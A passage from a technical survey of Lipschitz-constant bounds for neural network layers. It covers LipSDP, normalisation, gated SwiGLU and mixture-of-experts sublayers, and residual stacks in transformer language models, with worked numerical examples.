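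For deeper networks, Scaman and Virmaux propose SeqLip, which splits the network into pairs of successive matrices and maximises over the patterns between them. With one hidden layer there is only one pair, so SeqLip is the pattern maximum. They tried every pattern in layers of up to 20 units. For wider layers they used a greedy search, and they kept only the top 200 singular directions of very large matrices.

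Greedy SeqLip can miss the worst pattern and return too small a number, so it gives an estimate rather than a Lipschitz bound. On networks with 20 units per layer, it came within 0.01% of the full search, but that comparison is infeasible at widths in the thousands.

For a ten-layer network with two inputs, the product bound was 19,248 and SeqLip gave 2,463, but the steepest slope found on a fine grid of inputs was only 17.1. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Much of the looseness in these bounds builds up over many activation layers, whereas a feed-forward sublayer has only one.

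### Averaged-operator bounds

A valid improvement for a wide sublayer needs only one more spectral norm. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the fact that ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value:

$$\max(0,x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

The identity half passes through both matrices as one linear map, $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Taking absolute values never increases a distance, so the ordinary product argument covers the other half. Adding the two gives the bound

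$$\tfrac12\|W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\|+\tfrac12\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|.$$

For the diagonal example this is $\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times9=6$.

The same split works for any activation whose slope stays between two limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Subtracting the line whose slope is the midpoint of the interval leaves a function whose slope is never larger in size than half the interval's width. GELU's slopes run from −0.129 to 1.129, so the midpoint is 0.5 and the half-width is 0.629. At GPT-2's basic initialization the bound becomes

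$$0.5\times1.35+0.629\times2.76\approx2.4,$$

compared with 3.1 from the two-matrix bound. The extra norm belongs to a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, so even a very wide hidden layer poses no difficulty.

Combettes and Pesquet prove such bounds for networks of any depth, but the number of terms doubles with each additional activation. In their tests on 1,000 random ReLU networks with three small matrices each, the averaged-operator bound was on average 67% of the product bound, and the pattern maximum was 45%. They also show that if no weight is negative, the norm of the matrices' product is a valid bound, because switching a unit off cannot increase the stretch.

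### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search over patterns with a convex optimisation problem, LipSDP. For one hidden layer, take two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. The hidden vector before the activation changes by $u=W_{\text{in}}\Delta$, and after the activation by some vector $v$. If the activation's slope lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then each $v_k$ lies between $\alpha u_k$ and $\beta u_k$, and therefore

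$$(v_k-\alpha u_k)(\beta u_k-v_k)\ge0.$$

This inequality is all that LipSDP uses about the activation. Now give each hidden unit a non-negative weight $t_k$, its multiplier, and suppose that for some number $\rho$

$$\|W_{\text{out}}v\|^2+2\sum_k t_k(v_k-\alpha u_k)(\beta u_k-v_k)\le\rho\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

holds for all vectors $\Delta$ and $v$. For changes that the activation can actually produce, the sum is never negative. Dropping it leaves $\|W_{\text{out}}v\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta\|^2$, so $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound.

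The condition is quadratic in $\Delta$ and $v$, so it can be written as a matrix inequality. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,W_{\text{in}}^\top TW_{\text{in}}-\rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\,W_{\text{in}}^\top T\\ (\alpha+\beta)\,TW_{\text{in}} & -2T+W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}\end{pmatrix}\preceq0,$$

where $M\preceq0$ means that $z^\top Mz\le0$ for every vector $z$. Both $\rho$ and $T$ enter linearly. Finding the smallest $\rho$ is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves to a global minimum. The work grows polynomially with the width, where the pattern search grows exponentially. Any $T$ that satisfies the inequality proves a bound, so anyone can check a solver's answer separately, for example with a Cholesky factorisation.

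For ReLU, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. Eliminating $v$, a step that *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses to show that a solution always exists, gives

$$\rho=\big\|W_{\text{in}}^\top T\,(2T-W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}})^{-1}\,TW_{\text{in}}\big\|,$$

provided that $2T-W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}$ is positive definite. In the diagonal example every matrix is diagonal, so $\rho$ is the larger of two fractions:

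$$\frac{9t_1^2}{2t_1-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{t_2^2}{2t_2-9}.$$

The first is smallest at $t_1=1$ and the second at $t_2=9$, and both then equal 9. The bound is $\sqrt9=3$, the true constant.

LipSDP can also use a single multiplier for the whole layer to save time. In the example, both fractions then equal 25 at $t=5$, which gives a bound of 5. Setting every multiplier to $\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2$ never gives a value above the two-matrix bound, so the optimum can't exceed it either. Even with one multiplier per unit, the result can't fall below the pattern maximum, because the inequality allows every fixed choice of slopes.

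Fazlyab and colleagues require $\alpha\ge0$ and state that all activations used in deep learning qualify, but GELU and SiLU do not, because their slopes can be negative. The derivation above doesn't depend on the sign of $\alpha$, so it still holds for them. In the diagonal example, LipSDP gives 3.39 for GELU and the two-matrix bound gives 10.16. Setting $\alpha=0$ for GELU would invalidate the proof, because its negative slopes would fall outside the assumed interval.

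### The error in the coupled multipliers

The original LipSDP paper also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of hidden units, and presented this version as the most accurate. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with a network of one input and two tanh units:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

Both hidden units receive the same change when $x$ moves, and the coupled multiplier depends only on the difference between those changes, so the terms that should put a lower limit on $\rho$ vanish. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive $\rho$, and the theorem would certify a Lipschitz constant near zero, although the true constant is close to 1.

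The proof mistakenly treats two hidden units as copies of one function. They share an activation function, but the proof compares changes from each unit's current value. Two units with different values are on different parts of its curve, so the same change in input can produce different changes in output. The difference between these output changes is therefore not bounded in the way the proof requires.

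Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with diagonal multipliers only, the form given above. Bounds from the coupled version are unproven, including the reported results that nearly equaled the norm of the product of the weight matrices. That norm can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, although Fazlyab and colleagues treated it as a lower bound. For $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the norm is 2 and the constant is 1. The coupling error also affected *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which splits LipSDP into smaller problems. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) point out in *ECLipsE* that its method is valid only without coupling.

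*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives correct couplings for ReLU and lowers the bound for one very small network by about 6%, from 1.2528 to 1.1817. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activations such as GroupSort, which sorts hidden entries within groups and so does not act on each entry separately.

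### Solvers and the widths they reach

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on networks with one hidden layer, the same shape as a feed-forward sublayer. With 3,000 hidden units and one multiplier per unit, it took 735 seconds on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The feed-forward sublayers in the smallest GPT-2 are slightly wider than this. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 units multiplied the time by nine. At that rate, a layer with 12,000 units would take about 16 hours, if it fitted in memory.

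Later solvers have mostly sped up the computation of bounds for deep networks. In ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani split the large matrix inequality exactly into one small condition per layer, then choose the multipliers layer by layer. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, they give the computational complexity as order $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP and $nm^4$ for ECLipsE. A sublayer has $n=1$, so both are of order $m^4$. On random networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE failed to finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300.

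Their faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, which reduces the cost to $nm^3$. It handled 50 layers of 1,000 units in 15.63 seconds. For a single hidden layer with ReLU, its bound $L$ satisfies

$$L^2=\Big\|W_{\text{out}}\Big(\lambda I-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{in}}^\top\Big)^{-1}W_{\text{out}}^\top\Big\|,\qquad\lambda=\frac{2}{\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2}.$$

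The inverse stretches every direction by at least $1/\lambda$, so $L$ can't be less than the two-matrix bound divided by $\sqrt2$. In the diagonal example it is 6.55.

| Method, with ReLU | Bound on the diagonal example | Main computation for one sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-matrix bound | 9 | two spectral norms |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.55 | one matrix inverse and two norms |
| Averaged operators | 6 | three spectral norms |
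| LipSDP, one multiplier | 5 | a search over one number |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 3 | a semidefinite program |
| Pattern maximum | 3 | up to $2^h$ patterns |

The order of tightness among the methods that need less computation depends on the matrices. If each 1 in the example becomes a 2, ECLipsE-Fast gives 7.22 and the averaged-operator bound gives 7.5.

Faster methods can also lose too much accuracy. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff, a solver designed to use less memory, on two large GPUs, its bounds for their 50-layer networks were 10,000 to a million times the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product of norms.

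None of the layers timed in these experiments, including the one with 3,000 units, came from a language model. The trained networks in the ECLipsE experiments classified handwritten digits and had at most 400 units per layer. On those networks, ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP gave very similar bounds, so the extra multipliers tightened the bounds very little.

The averaged-operator bound and the single-multiplier form of LipSDP look practical for a language-model sublayer with thousands of hidden units, since both need only standard matrix operations. With one hidden layer and ReLU, the single-multiplier form doesn't need a semidefinite solver, because any $t$ above $\tfrac12\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2$ gives a valid bound and a simple search finds the best one. Using one multiplier per unit still takes a lot of computation at the widths of large models.

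## Normalisation and gating: sublayers without a global two-matrix bound

The bounds so far apply to a sublayer that feeds its input straight into the up-projection. Most current language models normalise each token's vector first, and many use a gated sublayer such as SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input entry by entry. Normalisation is very sensitive to small changes when its input is close to zero. Gating makes the sensitivity grow with the norm of the input, so a gated sublayer has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Normalising the input first gives a finite bound, because it limits the norm of the vector that reaches the gate, but the bound is enormous at ordinary settings.

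### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$N(x)=g\odot\frac{x}{r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. The vector $x/r(x)$ has an RMS below 1, so the output is never longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain. At a width of 4,096 with every gain equal to 1, that limit is 64.

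Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derive the sensitivity of RMSNorm from its Jacobian. With all gains equal to 1, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{r(x)}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r(x)^2}\right).$$

The bracket leaves any step perpendicular to $x$ unchanged, so RMSNorm multiplies such a step by $1/r(x)$. A step along $x$ is also multiplied by $\varepsilon/r(x)^2$, which is nearly zero for ordinary inputs because rescaling an input hardly affects the output. The norm of the Jacobian is therefore $1/r(x)$, and with other gains it is at most the largest gain divided by $r(x)$.

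Since $r(x)$ is never smaller than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the largest gain divided by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is a Lipschitz bound over all inputs. For a gain of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the bound is about 316. It is tight because the Jacobian at $x=0$ has exactly this norm. With these values, moving the input from zero to a vector with an RMS size of 0.001 moves the output by an RMS distance of 0.30.

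Away from zero, $\varepsilon$ hardly matters, and the factor is close to the gain divided by the RMS size of the input:

| RMS size of the input | Sensitivity with gain 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A certificate for one input can use these smaller values. Every vector within distance $\delta$ of $x$ has length at least $\|x\|-\delta$, which gives a lower limit on $r$ and so a local Lipschitz bound.

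LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so the same bounds hold with the standard deviation in place of the RMS size. But LayerNorm is steepest at different inputs, the vectors whose entries are all nearly equal, and these can be long. For example, a vector of 4,096 fives has length 320 and a standard deviation of zero.

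When normalisation precedes an ungated sublayer, the normalisation factor multiplies the two-matrix bound. That bound was 3.1 at GPT-2's basic initialization, so the normalised sublayer has a bound of about 990 over all inputs, but only about 3.1 near inputs with a standard deviation of 1. The true global constant is also large. GELU has slope ½ at zero, so with all biases zero the Jacobian at zero input is $\tfrac12 W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}/\sqrt\varepsilon$, apart from the subtraction of the mean. Its norm is about $0.5\times1.35\times316$, or 213, so no valid global bound can be lower than about 213.

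### Conventions for ε

Published constants for normalisation differ widely, partly because authors treat $\varepsilon$ differently. Chen and colleagues add it to the mean square, as in the formula above. Adding it to the RMS after the square root would make the constant $1/\varepsilon$, or 100,000. Adding it to the sum of squares instead of the mean would multiply Chen and colleagues' constant by $\sqrt d$.

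Ye and colleagues point out that LayerNorm without $\varepsilon$ has no Lipschitz bound. They add $\varepsilon$ to the variance and give the constant as $N\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the vector of gains and $N$ is the number of entries. For 768 entries, gains of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this is about 243,000. The bound is valid, but the factor of $N$ is unnecessary.

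Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studies networks that apply the same block many times and therefore need it to have a small Lipschitz constant. He uses RMSNorm with a single gain $\tau$ and sets $\varepsilon=\tau^2$, which makes the Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm exactly 1. With a gain of 1, $\varepsilon$ is also 1, which is 100,000 times the common value of $10^{-5}$.

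Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, leave $\varepsilon$ out and give the sensitivity at a particular input.

| Source | Normalisation | Treatment of $\varepsilon$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | RMSNorm | added to the mean square | largest gain$/\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Ye and colleagues | LayerNorm | added to the variance | $N\times$ largest gain$/\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
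| Pethick | RMSNorm with gain $\tau$ | $\tau^2$ added to the mean square | 1 |
| Takase and colleagues | LayerNorm with gain 1 | omitted | 1/standard deviation, at one input |

Chen and colleagues make an error when they combine their bounds into a formula for a whole layer. The normalisation factor in front of the feed-forward sublayer has $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ in the denominator instead of the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ they had proved. At a width of 4,096, this reduces the factor from 316 to 4.9, which is too small to be a valid bound.

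### The Gaussian estimate in "Spike No More"

Takase and colleagues combined the normalisation factor with the norms of the two matrices to explain loss spikes, the sudden jumps in training loss that can ruin a training run. They assumed that the weights are independent Gaussians and, for simplicity, that the activation is the identity. For a sublayer with normalisation in front and a residual connection around it, their bound on the Jacobian is

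$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt h\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the entries of the two matrices, $\sigma_x$ is that of the input, and $h$ is the hidden width. The 1 comes from the residual connection, which passes the input through unchanged.

In the derivation, Takase and colleagues drop a matrix from the Jacobian of LayerNorm because each of its entries is tiny in a wide model. The matrix is $zz^\top/d$, where $z$ is the normalised input. It is not negligible, since its spectral norm is 1, but keeping it does not change the result. The Jacobian still has norm $1/\sigma_x$ because the matrix affects only steps along $z$.

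By this formula, the bound at the start of training depends strongly on the size of the embeddings. A widely used initialization draws the embeddings and most weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$, and the down-projection with that value divided by $\sqrt{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of layers. For a model with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and a hidden width of 8,192, $\sigma_1\sigma_2(\sqrt d+\sqrt h)^2$ is about 0.52. In the first layers, $\sigma_x$ is close to the standard deviation of the embeddings, about 0.014, and the bound is about 38. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d$, as the original transformer did, raises $\sigma_x$ to 0.63 and lowers the bound to about 1.8.

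Takase and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters to test this. With the standard initialisation, the larger model's loss spiked early and exploded after about 13,000 steps. Rescaling or normalising the embeddings prevented the spikes. These results support the link between small Jacobians and stable training, but the formula can't certify a trained model. Like the earlier GPT-2 figures, it holds only before training, and it describes typical inputs rather than the worst case. Takase and colleagues reached the same conclusion about stability for ReLU, SiLU and SwiGLU.

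### Why gating removes the global bound

SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020, computes

$$f(x)=W_o\big[\text{SiLU}(W_gx)\odot W_vx\big].$$

The gate projection $W_g$ and the value projection $W_v$ both map the input to the hidden layer, and $W_o$ is the down-projection. With one input, one hidden unit and all weights equal to 1, the function is $x\,\text{SiLU}(x)=x^2/(1+e^{-x})$, which is almost exactly $x^2$ for large positive $x$. A step from 10 to 11 raises the output by about 21, and one from 100 to 101 raises it by about 201. This increase grows without limit with $x$, so no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ holds for all inputs.

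The same happens with full matrices. Take any direction $u$ and follow the output at $tu$ as $t$ grows. Far from zero SiLU behaves like ReLU, so

$$\frac{f(tu)}{t^2}\;\to\;W_o\big[\text{ReLU}(W_gu)\odot W_vu\big].$$

If this limit is nonzero in even one direction, the output grows quadratically with the input's length along that direction. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant grows at most linearly, so the sublayer has no such constant. The limit is zero in every direction only for degenerate matrices, such as $W_v = 0$.

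The multiplication is the cause, and a bounded gate would not help. If a sigmoid replaced SiLU, the gate would stay between 0 and 1, but the slope of $\text{sigmoid}(x_1)\,x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ would be $x_2/4$ at $x_1=0$, which has no upper limit.

### A bound for inputs of limited length

If all inputs satisfy $\|x\|\le R$, the gated sublayer has a local Lipschitz bound. By the product rule, a tiny step $v$ from $x$ changes the output by approximately

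$$W_o\big[\text{SiLU}'(W_gx)\odot W_vx\odot W_gv+\text{SiLU}(W_gx)\odot W_vv\big].$$

The entry-by-entry product of two vectors is at most as long as one of them times the largest absolute entry of the other. Pethick applies this to both terms:

1. In the first term, the slope of SiLU is at most 1.10. Each entry of $W_vx$ is the inner product of a row with $x$, so it is at most $\text{row}(W_v)\,R$, where $\text{row}(W)$ is the row norm. The vector $W_gv$ has length at most $\|W_g\|\|v\|$.
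2. In the second term, $|\text{SiLU}(t)|\le|t|$, so no entry of $\text{SiLU}(W_gx)$ exceeds $\text{row}(W_g)\,R$ in size. The vector $W_vv$ has length at most $\|W_v\|\|v\|$.

Adding the two and applying $W_o$ gives the bound

$$L=\|W_o\|\,R\,\big(1.10\,\text{row}(W_v)\,\|W_g\|+\text{row}(W_g)\,\|W_v\|\big).$$

Suppose $R=64$, all three spectral norms are 2, and both row norms are 1. The bound is then $2\times64\times(2.2+2)$, or about 538. The row norm never exceeds the spectral norm, so using spectral norms throughout is also valid, but it gives a looser bound of about 1,075.

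Using row norms instead of the spectral norm can reduce the bound by more than a factor of two. In a Gaussian matrix with four times as many rows as columns, a typical row norm is about a third of the spectral norm.

Unlike the two-matrix bound, this bound depends on the biases. A bias on the value projection adds to the entries that multiply the gate's slope, which increases the bound, so any bias in the two projections needs its own term.

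The bound can also be improved at no extra cost. Pethick's appendix notes that in each of the two terms, either factor can be the one measured by its largest entry, and it lists the four resulting bounds. Both terms turn out to offer a choice between the same two products, $\text{row}(W_g)\|W_v\|$ and $\text{row}(W_v)\|W_g\|$. Taking the smaller one in both places gives

$$L=2.10\,\|W_o\|\,R\,\min\big\{\text{row}(W_g)\,\|W_v\|,\ \text{row}(W_v)\,\|W_g\|\big\},$$

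which is never worse than the formula in his theorem. In the example the two products are equal, so the bound stays at 538. If the row norm of $W_g$ were 0.5 instead of 1, the theorem's formula would give 410 and this one 269.

Bounds can be much tighter around a single known input, because the hidden entries can be computed. The row-norm bound has to cover an input that points exactly along the longest row, which in the example could make an entry of $W_vx$ as large as 64. For an input with 4,096 entries and length 64 in a random direction, the entries of $W_vx$ are typically about 1 in size, and the largest of 11,000 is about 4. Within a distance of 0.1 of that input, no entry can grow by more than 0.1. Replacing 64 with 4.1 in the formula reduces the bound from 538 to about 34. Rows of trained matrices can line up with typical inputs, so the reduction for a real model may be smaller.

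The row norms of $W_{\text{in}}$ also limit the hidden entries of a squared-ReLU sublayer, so the sublayer has a finite Lipschitz bound on the same region. Without biases, Pethick's argument gives the bound $2\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|\,\text{row}(W_{\text{in}})\,R$, which is 512 for the norms in the example.

### Normalisation in front of a gated sublayer

RMSNorm supplies the limit $R$. With a width of 4,096 and gains of 1, every vector that reaches the gated sublayer has length at most 64, whatever the residual stream contains. Chen and colleagues use this limit to show that a normalised SwiGLU sublayer has a finite bound, but they don't calculate it.

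Multiplying the two worst cases of the example gives $538\times316$, or about 170,000. But they can't occur together. RMSNorm is steepest at zero, where its output is zero as well, and the Jacobian of SwiGLU vanishes there if it has no biases. Pethick therefore bounds the product of the output's length and the sensitivity. For RMSNorm with gain 1 and an input of RMS size $\rho$, this product is

$$\|N(x)\|\,\|J_N(x)\|=\frac{\sqrt d\,\rho}{\rho^2+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\sqrt d}{2\sqrt\varepsilon},$$

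where $J_N$ is the Jacobian of the normalisation. The maximum lies at $\rho=\sqrt\varepsilon$. The result is exactly half of the naive product, about 85,000 in the example. For inputs with an RMS size well above 0.003, the local value is about 538 divided by that size.

Pethick's theorem gives a far smaller figure because it assumes a different normalisation layer. With $\varepsilon=\tau^2$, the bound for the whole normalised sublayer is

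$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\tau}{2}\,\|W_o\|\,\big(1.10\,\text{row}(W_v)\,\|W_g\|+\text{row}(W_g)\,\|W_v\|\big),$$

which for $\tau=1$ is about 269 in the example. This figure doesn't apply to a model trained with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. An input with an RMS size of 1 leaves ordinary RMSNorm at almost the same size, but Pethick's version shrinks it to 0.71, so swapping one for the other changes what the model computes.

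Unequal gains make the bound looser than it has to be. If one gain is 5 and the rest are 1, the bound is multiplied by 25, because the largest gain enters through both the length of the output and the sensitivity. Multiplying each column of $W_g$ and $W_v$ by its corresponding gain and setting all gains to 1 leaves the function unchanged. The bound never gets larger, and it gets much smaller if the columns with large gains have small entries.

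The normalisation has to come before the gate. With normalisation only on the output, $\text{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ has no global Lipschitz bound. At $x_2=0$ the product is zero, where normalisation is steepest, and its slope with respect to $x_2$ is $\text{SiLU}(x_1)$, which grows without bound as $x_1$ increases. Both common transformer layouts normalise before the gate. In the original layout, which normalises after each addition, the normalisation after attention acts on the vector that enters the feed-forward sublayer.

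Even with Pethick's normalisation, proving a bound of 1 requires very small weights. If $\|W_o\|=1$, $\tau=1$ and the width is 4,096, the product of the row norm and the spectral norm can be at most about 0.015. Pethick recommends making the row norm $\sqrt{d/h}$ times the spectral norm, which is half the spectral norm when the hidden layer is four times as wide as the input. The spectral norms of $W_g$ and $W_v$ can then be at most 0.17 and their row norms at most 0.086.

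### Tests of joint row and spectral limits

Because the bound contains both kinds of norm, Pethick proposes limiting both when training the gate and value projections. He tested this on an artificial classification task with ten classes. The inputs were random vectors with 64 entries, and a fixed SwiGLU teacher network with 256 hidden units supplied the labels. He trained networks of the same shape with different limits on their weights, then used the margin certificate to compute each certified radius from the trained weights.

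In one version of the task, the teacher's gate and value projections were full Gaussian matrices. Limiting only the spectral norm, with the Muon optimizer, gave a median certified radius of about 0.0040 among runs that reached 70% accuracy. Limiting the row norm as well made the radius 1.2 times as large and raised the best accuracy from 77.1% to 79.3%. Limiting the size of each weight separately, with Adam, gave a radius of 0.0025.

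In the other version, only eight rows of each projection were nonzero, so the teacher used only eight of its hidden units. The additional row limit then made no difference. Pethick's explanation is that a purely spectral limit makes poor use of a wide hidden layer, because spreading the weight evenly over many units leaves each row short and each hidden entry small. In the full Gaussian version, training under the spectral limit concentrated the gate matrix until the norm of its longest row reached 97% of its spectral norm.

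The certificates being compared are sound, but the improvement is modest, and Pethick designed the task to show when the row limit would help. The radii are also tiny. The inputs had a typical length of 8, so a radius of 0.0048 covers changes of about 0.06% of that.

He also tried the idea on a four-layer language model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. He applied the joint limit only to the direction of each update, not to the weights. The model reached the Muon run's final loss in 1,220 steps, while Muon needed 1,302. This is evidence about training speed, not robustness, because the weights could still grow.

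### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many of the largest language models replace the single feed-forward sublayer with a mixture of experts. This sublayer contains many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token, and the output is a weighted sum of their results. This selection saves computation but can make the sublayer discontinuous.

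A router chooses between two experts, $E_1(x)=x$ and $E_2(x)=-x$, both of which a small ReLU network can compute. It scores them by the first and second entries of the input, respectively, and only the higher-scoring expert runs, with weight 1. The input $(1.001,\,1)$ goes to the first expert, which returns it unchanged. The input $(1,\,1.001)$ goes to the second, which returns $(-1,\,-1.001)$. The inputs are 0.0014 apart and the outputs are 2.83 apart, a ratio of about 2,000. Moving the inputs closer to the tie, one on each side, makes the ratio arbitrarily large.

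The sublayer therefore has no finite Lipschitz bound on any region that contains such a tie, even if the region is small and each expert has a constant of 1. With larger $k$ and softmax weights, the jump is smaller but doesn't disappear. When experts $i$ and $j$ tie for last place, either would receive the same weight $p$ if selected, so swapping them moves the output by $p\,\|E_i(x)-E_j(x)\|$. The jump is zero only if the two experts agree at that point.

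Away from ties a local bound is possible. Let $\rho_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$, so that its score is $\rho_i^\top x$. The gap between a selected expert $i$ and an unselected expert $j$ changes by at most $\|\rho_i-\rho_j\|$ per unit of distance. The selection therefore stays the same within a radius of

$$\min_{i,\,j}\ \frac{\rho_i^\top x-\rho_j^\top x}{\|\rho_i-\rho_j\|},$$

where $i$ runs over the selected experts and $j$ over the others. This is the margin certificate applied to the router. If the scores differ by 0.5 and the rows by 2, for example, that pair can't change places within a distance of 0.25.

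Inside this radius the output is a smooth mixture of fixed experts, provided that the experts themselves are smooth. Suppose that the weights are a softmax over the selected scores. If each selected expert has Lipschitz bound $L_E$ in the region and an output no longer than $M$, the mixture has the bound

$$L_E+\tfrac12\,M\,\max_{i,\,i'}\|\rho_i-\rho_{i'}\|,$$

with both indices running over the selected experts. The second term covers the shift of weight from one expert to another, since a change in the scores can alter the weights by a total of at most half the largest difference between the score changes.

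If the region includes a tie, a certifier has to check every selection that can occur there and account for the jumps between them. Pethick gives no bound for mixtures of experts and leaves open whether Lipschitz certificates can guide the design of optimizers for them.

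## From one sublayer to the whole model: residual connections, attention and depth

A transformer applies its sublayers one after another and adds each output to the residual stream. Bounding the whole model requires a rule for this addition, a bound for the attention sublayers, and a way to handle the embedding and output matrices. Depth is the main difficulty because the bounds of successive sublayers multiply.

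### Residual connections

A sublayer $F$ with Lipschitz bound $L_F$ turns the stream $x$ into $x+F(x)$. For two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x+F(x)-y-F(y)\|\le\|x-y\|+\|F(x)-F(y)\|\le(1+L_F)\,\|x-y\|.$$

A stack of sublayers with bounds $L_1,\dots,L_N$ therefore has the bound $(1+L_1)(1+L_2)\cdots(1+L_N)$. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, also compute sensitivities for whole architectures by multiplying the sensitivities of components in sequence and adding those of components in parallel. In a residual connection, the parallel components are the sublayer and the identity, which has bound 1.

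The rule is exact for $F(x)=x$, where the sum $x+F(x)=2x$ doubles every distance. It is loose when the sublayer's output cancels part of its input. For $F(x)=-x/2$, the sum is $x/2$, which has Lipschitz constant 0.5, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5.

One layer that Brau and colleagues list, called CPL, relies on such cancellation:

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\,\text{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

This is a feed-forward sublayer with a residual connection, whose down-projection is a negative multiple of the transposed up-projection. The sublayer's two-matrix bound is 2, so the rule gives a bound of 3. But the Jacobian of the sum is $I-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}W^\top DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of $W^\top DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For twelve such layers the rule gives a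 bound of $3^{12} = 531{,}441$, but the true constant is still at most 1. An ordinary transformer learns its two matrices independently, so this cancellation is not guaranteed.

### Twelve feed-forward sublayers

At GPT-2's basic initialization, the two-matrix bound for one feed-forward sublayer was 3.12. A model made of twelve such sublayers with residual connections, and nothing else, has the bound

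$$4.12^{12}\approx2.4\times10^7.$$

If its scores for an input have a margin of 5, the certified radius is $5/(1.414\times2.4\times10^7)$, or about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. A typical token embedding at this initialization has length 0.55, almost four million times the certified radius.

Small improvements to each sublayer's bound have a large effect at this depth. The averaged-operator bound of about 2.4 per sublayer is 23% lower, and it reduces the bound for the whole stack by a factor of ten, to about 2.5 million. That figure still assumes that the change each sublayer adds points in the same direction as the change accumulated so far. A random matrix maps most vectors to nearly perpendicular ones, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem and the total grows more slowly.

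The illustration uses untrained weights and omits attention, normalisation, the output matrix and GPT-2's extra scaling of the down-projections. That scaling lowers the bound per sublayer to about 0.64. The bound for all twelve sublayers is then about 370, and a margin of 5 certifies a radius of about 0.01.

### Weighted residual connections

Some designs replace the plain sum with a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha F(x)$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The bound for one connection becomes

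$$(1-\alpha)+\alpha L_F=1+\alpha(L_F-1).$$

If $L_F$ is at most 1, so is this expression, and the bound never grows however many sublayers follow. If $L_F$ is larger, the growth still stops when $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to depth. With $N$ connections and $\alpha=1/N$, the product is

$$\left(1+\frac{L_F-1}{N}\right)^N<e^{L_F-1}.$$

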